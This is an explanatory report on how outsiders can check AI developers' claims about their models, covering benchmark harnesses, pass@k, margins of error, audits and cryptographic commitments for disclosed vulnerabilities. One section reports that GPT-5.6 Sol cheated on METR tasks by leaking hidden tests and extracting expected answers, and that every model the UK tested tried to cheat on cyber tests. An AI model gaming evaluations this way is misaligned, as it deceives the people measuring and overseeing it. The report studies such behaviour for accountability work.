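# Verifying AI Developers' Claims About Their Models, and Holding Developers to Them

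## What developers claim about their models and who can check it

Most of what the public knows about the most capable AI models comes from the companies that build them. These companies publish launch posts, tables of test scores and executives' essays. They also publish system cards, which are reports released alongside models that cover their tests, risks and safeguards. A capability claim is a developer's public statement that a model can, or cannot, do something. Customers, investors and governments act on such claims, mostly without having tested the models themselves.

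On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said in the same post that it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed a "leap in these cyber skills", meaning finding vulnerabilities (security flaws in software) and developing exploits (working ways to use those flaws). Anthropic gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, while everyone else had only a description of it.

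To check the claim of a "leap", a reader would need to know which of the two skills it refers to and which older model it starts from. If the evidence is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), the reader would also need details of the harness, which is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The reader would need to know which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, was tested, and how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means bringing out the most a model can do. If they worked harder on the new model than on the old one, part of the improvement comes from that extra effort. If the evidence is a list of discovered flaws, the reader would need the flaws themselves, the number of false alarms, the cost of the search and an account of how much people helped. Repeating any of this work would require the model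 itself. Anthropic's post offered a benchmark comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, descriptions of three flaws that software maintainers had already fixed, comments from partners, and pointers to a technical blog and the system card.

Confusion over checkpoints misled people in this case. Some argued that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was as good at cyber tasks as Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces part of the disagreement to the use of one name for two versions, an early internal checkpoint that scored close to GPT-5.5 and the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April.

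### Five kinds of claim

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6. For each of CyberGym's 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, the model gets a description and has to write code that crashes the affected program. Newport, in the sceptical essay *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, saw "solid incremental progress" in the two figures. The gap between them may be smaller than reported. Epoch AI later entered 74% for Opus 4.6, based on a note in one of Anthropic's system cards, and that figure reduces the gap from 16.5 points to about nine.

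A feat is something the model did at least once, such as finding a bug or proving a theorem. The first example in Anthropic's post was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A feat is vivid and often easy to confirm, but it doesn't show how many other attempts failed.

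A threshold statement is a developer's claim about whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Developers write that a model has "reached" the threshold, has "not reached" it, or that they "cannot rule out" that it has. The last wording commits them to very little, because it reports a lack of evidence without claiming that the model has or lacks the ability. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set one threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

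A comparison ranks one model against another. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said that the model found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 on an internal test of rediscovering CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up that reports the figure, warns readers to treat vendors' numbers as claims. A comparison can be wrong if either model's score is wrong or if the two models were tested under different conditions.

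The remaining kind is the claim of absence, which is a claim that the model cannot do something. Developers often make it by reporting a score of zero. Meta's safety report for its model Muse Spark gives 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of tasks from the security company Irregular in which a run counts only if the model completes the whole task. No number of failures can prove a claim of absence, though one success would refute it. An honest developer can also get a zero because it didn't try hard enough to elicit the capability, so elicitation matters more for these claims than for any other kind.

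### Four grades of checkability

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have inside knowledge of their systems but also a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often lack access to the systems. Claims therefore differ in whom a reader has to trust, and most fall into one of four grades.

A claim is recomputable if anyone can recalculate it from public material, without using the model or taking the developer's word. Most models' scores on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine V8, come close to this because the full records of their test runs are online. Epoch AI downloaded these records and rescored the models under a slightly different rule. The records for the April version of Mythos Preview were missing, so Epoch AI had to copy its scores from the benchmark's website.

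A claim is repeatable if anyone with access to the model can run the test again. Several organisations specialise in such testing. Vals AI, the company behind *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, runs all of its own evaluations, and on October 6, 2026 it listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90% on its main index. But even with access, measurement is not easy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and concluded that the models' abilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is saturation, which occurs when several models score near the maximum on a benchmark and it no longer separates them.

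A claim is attested if a named outsider with private access vouches for a finding about it, which may go against the developer. Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

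The lowest grade is the developer-only claim, which nobody outside the developer vouches for. An Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied largely on such claims. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and the report summarised only the survey's results. An outsider who cannot check the evidence can still judge the reasoning. METR (2026) did so and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample size and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

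The five examples fall on this scale as follows.

| Claim | Grade | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Score: Mythos Preview, 83.1% on CyberGym | Repeatable for organisations with access to the model, developer-only for the rest | How the model behaves under another harness |
| Feat: the OpenBSD flaw | Recomputable, as far as the flaw itself goes | How much people helped, and how many searches failed |
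| Threshold: research speed-up "not reached" | Attested: METR saw private evidence and doubted the claim | Most of that evidence |
| Comparison: Mythos 5.2 finds 10.2% more than Opus 5.5 | Developer-only | The test, the runs and both totals |
| Absence: Muse Spark, 0% on CyScenarioBench | Attested in part: Irregular told Epoch AI that laboratories' figures are comparable | How hard the testers tried |

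A single sentence in a launch post can make claims that differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Any competent programmer can study the OpenBSD flaw, because OpenBSD's code is public and the fix is out. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos Preview made nearly all of its discoveries without any human steering, but readers have only the company's word for that. The claim about human steering matters most, because people have used software to find old bugs for decades.

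A claim can also become easier to check over time. Describing the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of them Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the secret description. Nobody can recover the description from the fingerprint, and Anthropic cannot change the description later without being detected. Until the description is released, the fingerprint proves nothing about what it contains. Once Anthropic releases it, as it promised to do after each fix, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company had the description in April. Readers can also count the fingerprints for which Anthropic never releases a description.

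Attestation is the hardest grade to interpret, because its value depends on terms that the developer helps to set. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the text but redacted nothing. METR's larger study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, far more than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative before the study was published. The public can see that METR had good access and reached a conclusion, but has to trust METR on how it got from the evidence to that conclusion.

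### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Developers have a reason to exaggerate, because a stronger model attracts customers and the investors they need to cover their large costs. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Developers still have this motive when they withhold a model. In its April post, Anthropic warned of severe consequences if abilities like its model's spread, but it also said that participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output once their free credits ran out. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers bill. Similarly, in November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and limited the model to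 approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Restricting access may be responsible, but it also means that few people can contradict the announcement.

One argument for treating launch documents as advertising is that the developer picks the benchmarks, runs the tests, and decides which results to publish and when. Even if every statement in such a document is accurate, the selection can mislead readers. Newport concludes that readers should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until someone independent has verified them. He suspected that Mythos Preview was little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

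That suspicion has not held up well. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in developing exploits, but it could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Outsiders have therefore confirmed half of the "leap", though one of the four tests behind much of the jump, SCONE-Bench, is Anthropic's own. Sceptics' claims need the same checking as developers', and Newport's evidence also had a weakness. He cited experiments in which small, cheap models recovered the same flaws. A reader pointed out under the essay that the testers, from the security startup AISLE, had given those models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints.

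Developers also publish some unflattering results. TecAdmin found that Anthropic's own table for Claude Fable 5.2 shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on a test called AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Admitting such a small gap does Anthropic little harm and may make the rest of the table more credible, but an ordinary advertisement would have left it out. Newport's rule works well for developer-only claims, but if applied to every claim it would dismiss the OpenBSD flaw along with the promotional language.

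Developers' own safety policies give them a less familiar reason to understate what their AI can do. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's plan to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development by the time its AI makes two years of progress in one year. Those measures cost money and slow people down, and they are not due as long as the company can report that threshold as "not reached".

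The August 2026 report shows how small the margin can be. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers were getting a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded, as quoted by NDTV, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

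None of this proves a motive. An estimate just under two does support "not yet", taken literally, and a company can be cautious for reasons other than cost. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's study by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The disagreement is also partly about where the threshold lies. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the later findings together with Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anyone can dispute her reading of the policy, which is public, but most of the measurements are redacted. Anthropic also has incentives in both directions, since a factor of two would impress buyers of its shares but would make the safeguards due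 under its own policy.

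## How a benchmark score is made and re-run

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published a launch post for its model GPT-6 Astra with dozens of benchmark scores, and within hours it had changed several of them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post. Astra's score on an internal test of hallucination, presenting invented things as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI's listed score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some edits helped rivals, raising two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test by between one and two points. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, harness and run.

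This can happen without anyone inventing a number, because a score depends on a series of choices, and the developer makes most of them.

| Step | What the developer can choose | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An internal version, or one without the usual safeguards | Whether customers can get that version |
| Harness | Prompts, tools and memory | Whether every model in the table ran in the same one |
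| Budget | Reasoning effort, tokens, turns and hours | The limits, and how often the model hit them |
| Attempts | One try, or the best of several | The number of tries, and who or what picked the winner |
| Grader | A program, a person or another model, and a rule on cheating | The rule, and how many runs it affected |
| Task set | The whole benchmark, a subset or a modified version | The number of tasks, and whether they are public |
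| Statistic | An average, the best run or the best setting | The number of runs and the margin of error |

Readers seldom get all the settings they need to repeat a test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both published a result, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these basic settings and the developers reported none.

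### Which version took the test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says in its small print that the company's research environment may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT, because the system prompts and tools differ. For cybersecurity the difference is large. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 flaws in the V8 engine, but OpenAI ran it without production safeguards. The version customers got at launch refuses to write even a demonstration exploit for a flaw. The 100% is useful for judging how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards failed, but not for deciding whether a security team should subscribe.

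Rivals' scores have the same problem. For two tests in its table, OpenAI used results from Anthropic's Mythos as the score for Fable, which it described as the same model with more safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, the medical test, Fable 5.1 refused some questions and OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer them, so the 58.1% listed for Fable includes Opus 5's answers. OpenAI disclosed both facts in footnotes.

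Reports in 2025 accused Meta of publishing scores for its model Llama 4 from an internal version that was not publicly available. According to Forlini, Meta denied this, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the company had "fudged" the results. The scores for OpenAI's o3 are better documented. In late 2024, a preview version scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles, at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on that test's successor, reports that o3-medium, one of the versions OpenAI later released, scored 53% on the same set of puzzles. The computing budgets probably differed as well, so the change of version may not explain the whole drop.

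### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness can affect a score more than the checkpoint does. The clearest example is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the same series, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The test consists of small puzzle games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn the controls and the goal, and they score higher if they need few actions compared with people.

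The argument about the harness began before Astra. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction (summarising a long conversation so that the model can continue it). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

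The foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant preserving its hidden reasoning between requests and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each level of reasoning effort on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish.

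| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

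Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every reasoning setting. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and compared that figure in a table with Sol's 7.8%. It explained in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison attributes the effect of the better memory in OpenAI's harness to the new model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatch.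 The like-for-like scores still show an eightfold increase, which OpenAI could have reported without needing a footnote.

In OpenAI's post, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said the model had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That finding also comes from the adapter runs. In its own report, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

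OpenAI reasonably argues that people playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and so does the model in its products. A test that wipes the model's reasoning after each move therefore measures something few customers will experience. The foundation replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the minimal interface, and that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. The two setups measure different things, and the foundation now publishes both scores. OpenAI's argument supports the 99.9% as a description of its product, but it doesn't justify the row in OpenAI's table. A different harness can also raise a score. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built one in which Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the leaderboard, cleared every level.

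### Limits, settings and second tries

Even within one harness, a score can depend on when the model is made to stop. OpenAI built an internal version of ExploitBench from 20 recent flaws in V8, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Its predecessor, Sol, scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, so Astra's score was either about seven times Sol's or a little over three times. After publication, OpenAI replaced the lower figure with the higher one. It then told Forlini that it might switch back, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A copy of the post shows 5.5% again, with a footnote describing it as an artefact of the turn limit.

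The post also says that its scores "are the maximum at any effort". On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the draft that journalists received before the launch had 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort, while the published figure matches the run at high effort, the best of the six. Picking the best of several noisy results pushes the reported score upwards. If six settings were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the best of the six would average about 2.5 points too high. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, spoke of "benchmaxxing", which means re-running tests under different conditions to get a higher score.

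Allowing the model several attempts at each task has a much larger effect. Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a p = 10% chance of solving a task on each of k = 16 independent attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so pass@16 is about 81%. A developer could truthfully report either 10% or 81% for the same model, depending on the number of attempts. Comparing one model's pass@16 with another's pass@1 would therefore make two equally capable models look very different.

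The formula applies to a single task and gives the wrong result when applied to the average over a whole benchmark. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Putting 55.9% into the formula gives 96% for four attempts. Sol scored far lower, presumably because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and repeated attempts don't help much with a task that is beyond the model. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A reader who knows only one of a model's two scores can't calculate the other.

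Whether pass@k is a fair measure depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can see at once which of sixteen exploits works, but a patient with sixteen different answers to a medical question cannot tell which is right. For the patient's use, the single-attempt score is the one that matters.

### When a model cheats

Every test needs a rule for what counts as solving a task. For the medical test, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers, including those of Anthropic's models, and adjusted the scores for answer length. A different grader could score the same answers differently. The grading rule matters even more when a model passes without doing the intended work.

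METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks the model completes half of the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

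METR then calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours.

The last figure is about 24 times the first. None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied,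 to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly reflects how the test was designed.

Other models have behaved like Sol. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute checked for cheating in cyber tests tried to cheat.

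### How many tasks a narrow lead needs

OpenAI's table gives Astra 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and Sol 92.5%. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set of 120 tasks for such scores, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On 120 tasks, the two scores correspond to 114 and 111 correct answers, so Astra leads by three tasks.

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a share p of n independent tasks, it is

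SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard errors are 2.0 percentage points for Astra and 2.4 for Sol. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so Astra's lead is 2.5 points, give or take 6.1, and Sol could be the better model on tasks of this kind. The set would need about 720 tasks, six times as many as it has, for a 2.5-point lead at these scores to be distinguishable from chance.

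This calculation treats the two results as separate samples, although both models were tested on the same puzzles. Comparing the results puzzle by puzzle can be more precise, but Astra's lead could still be due to chance. In the best case for Astra, it solved every puzzle Sol solved and three more. If the two models were equally good, each puzzle that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favor either model, and all three would favor the same model one time in four.

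The simple interval also breaks down for scores near 0% or 100%. Astra's 100% on the 41 flaws of ExploitBench has a standard error of zero, which would mean complete certainty from 41 examples. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width, where

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

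If each flaw counts as one independent trial, 41 successes out of 41 give an interval of 91% to 100% for the success rate. On ARC-AGI-2, the Wilson interval is 89.5% to 97.7% for Astra and 86.4% to 96.0% for Sol, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

A small test set can still show which of two models did better if the gap is large. On OpenAI's 20 recent flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Treating these as 20 trials each, the lead is about 34 points, give or take 24, which is enough to say that Astra did better, but not by how much. One pass over 20 flaws could only give a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in each run, but it doesn't add flaws. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the hallucination test because, as Reuel and Hardy told Forlini, the system card does not give the number of test items.

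Some rankings publish their margins of error. Arena is a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and it turns their votes into a rating. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the rankings for one week in October, lists Gemini 4 Argon first for coding with 1,562 points, plus or minus 17, and Claude Fable 5 second with 1,551, plus or minus 7. The article tells readers to treat gaps within the margin as ties, so Gemini 4 Argon shares first place.

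Margins of this kind do not account for the choice of harness. The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3 is not random error, so a larger set of games would not have removed it.

### Running the test again

An outsider who repeats a test can remove some of the developer's choices. ARC Prize does this most openly. It runs models with public code and configuration files, turns off extra tools by default, and publishes replays of the games in ARC-AGI-3. AI companies are among its donors, but its policy gives donors no access to the hidden tasks and no say over what it publishes. However, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 35.2% with none, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell whether that difference was luck. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the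 table above cost more than $17,000.

ARC Prize keeps its tasks secret to prevent contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. But testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending the questions to those servers. ARC Prize makes companies agree not to retain the questions, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It admits that some tasks may still leak, which is why it calls the set "semi-private".

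It looks for leaks and overfitting by comparing scores on public and hidden tasks. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave an early comparison in which icecuber, the winner of a 2020 competition, scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the hidden ones, while an entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. A drop like icecuber's suggests that a system is overfitted to the public tasks, although the public tasks in that version were also easier. The check is coarse. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation says that the public games are harder and expects higher scores on the hidden ones, and it accepts a difference of up to 15 points when it verifies outside submissions. But in the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, which uses the hidden ones. That 5.5-point gap is within the tolerance, so it would not count as a warning.

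Another defence against contamination is to use new tasks. OpenAI built its 20-flaw test because the older flaws in ExploitBench might have appeared in training data. Astra scored 100% on the old test and 39.0% on the new one. Contamination may explain much of the fall, but the new tasks may also be harder, since OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the fall comes from harder tasks.

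Epoch AI's rescoring of the ExploitBench records could catch mistakes in the scoring but not in how the models were run. Epoch AI also curates FrontierMath, whose problems are new and unpublished. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, whereas Epoch AI put earlier models such as GPT-4 below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI not to reveal this until the day of the presentation. Unpublished problems protect against contamination only if the developer hasn't seen them, and until that day outsiders had no reason to ask what OpenAI had received in return for its funding.

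Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists each test's number of questions and repeats, scoring method and weight, and marks which tests are private. OpenAI announced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but on this index Astra scored 61.2, against 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI included these figures in its own table. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index with more private tests and more weight on them, "to prevent gaming", and dropped one test that models had saturated. The index had reached version 5.0.1, with nine tests, by the time of Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Such changes keep the index useful but make scores from different versions hard to compare.

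Private tests also require readers to trust the tester instead of the developer, because readers can't check the hidden questions for faults. The tester usually reaches the model through the developer's servers and can't inspect which checkpoint is answering or what safeguards are placed in front of it. OpenAI notes that Sol came in two slightly different versions, one for programmers and business tools and the other for ordinary chat, so an independent score for one doesn't quite apply to the other.

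Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those differences must come from honest variation in harnesses and budgets, but nobody can tell how many without knowing the settings. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers report every score with its benchmark, its metric and the prompts they used. A second tester who got a different score could then start to find out why.

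## Claims that a model finds software vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic supported its claims about Claude Mythos Preview mainly with newly found flaws. It wrote that within a few weeks the model had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

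Zero-days avoid the contamination that can affect benchmarks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account, that a model cannot have read about a flaw that nobody knew about. In their search, the model received a program, its source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. It read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if it found something. Many copies worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy threw out trivial reports. Even if the model needed no human help after the first prompt, people had chosen the programs and designed the procedure.

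The obvious way to prove all this was to publish the flaws, but that would have helped attackers, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic made the announcement. By convention, people who find flaws wait 90 days before publishing them, or until about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes first. The claim therefore came months before most of the evidence. In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details and "just says 'trust us'". Outsiders have had four substitutes for publication: cryptographic commitments, CVE entries, confirmation by the people who maintain the software, and attempts to find the same flaws with other tools.

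### Sealed reports

Anthropic published fingerprints, called cryptographic commitments, for flaws that had not yet been fixed. For example, suppose a tester finds a flaw at line 4,321 of a program and wants to be able to prove this later without revealing the line now. The tester squares the number, which gives 18,671,041, and publishes only the last three digits, 041. After the flaw is fixed, the tester reveals 4,321, and anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published digits.

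This toy rule has two weaknesses. The square of 4,679 also ends in 041, so the tester could switch to that line afterwards. An outsider could also square every line number and narrow the possibilities to about eight in every thousand lines. A real hash function such as SHA-3, which Anthropic uses, removes the first weakness, because nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint. It removes the second only if the secret is hard to guess, like the exact wording of a whole technical report. A line number would still be easy to find, because anyone could hash every line number in the program and look for a match.

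Carlini and colleagues listed only 15 of these fingerprints in April, though they claimed to have found thousands of flaws. They promised to link each fingerprint to its document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Since May, Anthropic has also kept a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each fingerprint comes from a document that gives the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. When the waiting period ends, Anthropic publishes the document so that readers can check it against the ledger.

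Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind unopened fingerprints "could be empty". An opened document proves only that Anthropic had it when the fingerprint became public. It doesn't prove that the flaw is severe, because it only records what Claude and the reviewers thought. It also doesn't prove that the model worked autonomously, because the fields Anthropic lists don't include the prompts, the model version or the cost of the search.

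On the ledger, Anthropic (2026) says that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash, so a reader who wants proof of the date has to find a copy of the ledger that someone else saved. People do save such information. For example, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the first totals to a public security mailing list the day after they appeared. Anthropic had by then disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects.

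Commitments also depend on the developer opening them on time. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still unrevealed. It later counted 245 withdrawn entries, more than the 202 that the ledger marked as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). A withdrawal can be innocent, since correcting a detail in a document produces a new fingerprint and a new entry. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the fingerprint and the date, and can't tell a correction from a false alarm.

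### Why 271 fixes came with three credits

A CVE entry is easier to interpret than a fingerprint. It shows that someone with the authority to issue the number accepted the flaw as real, and it usually names the software and the person who reported the flaw. But counts of entries can be very misleading, as the browser Firefox shows.

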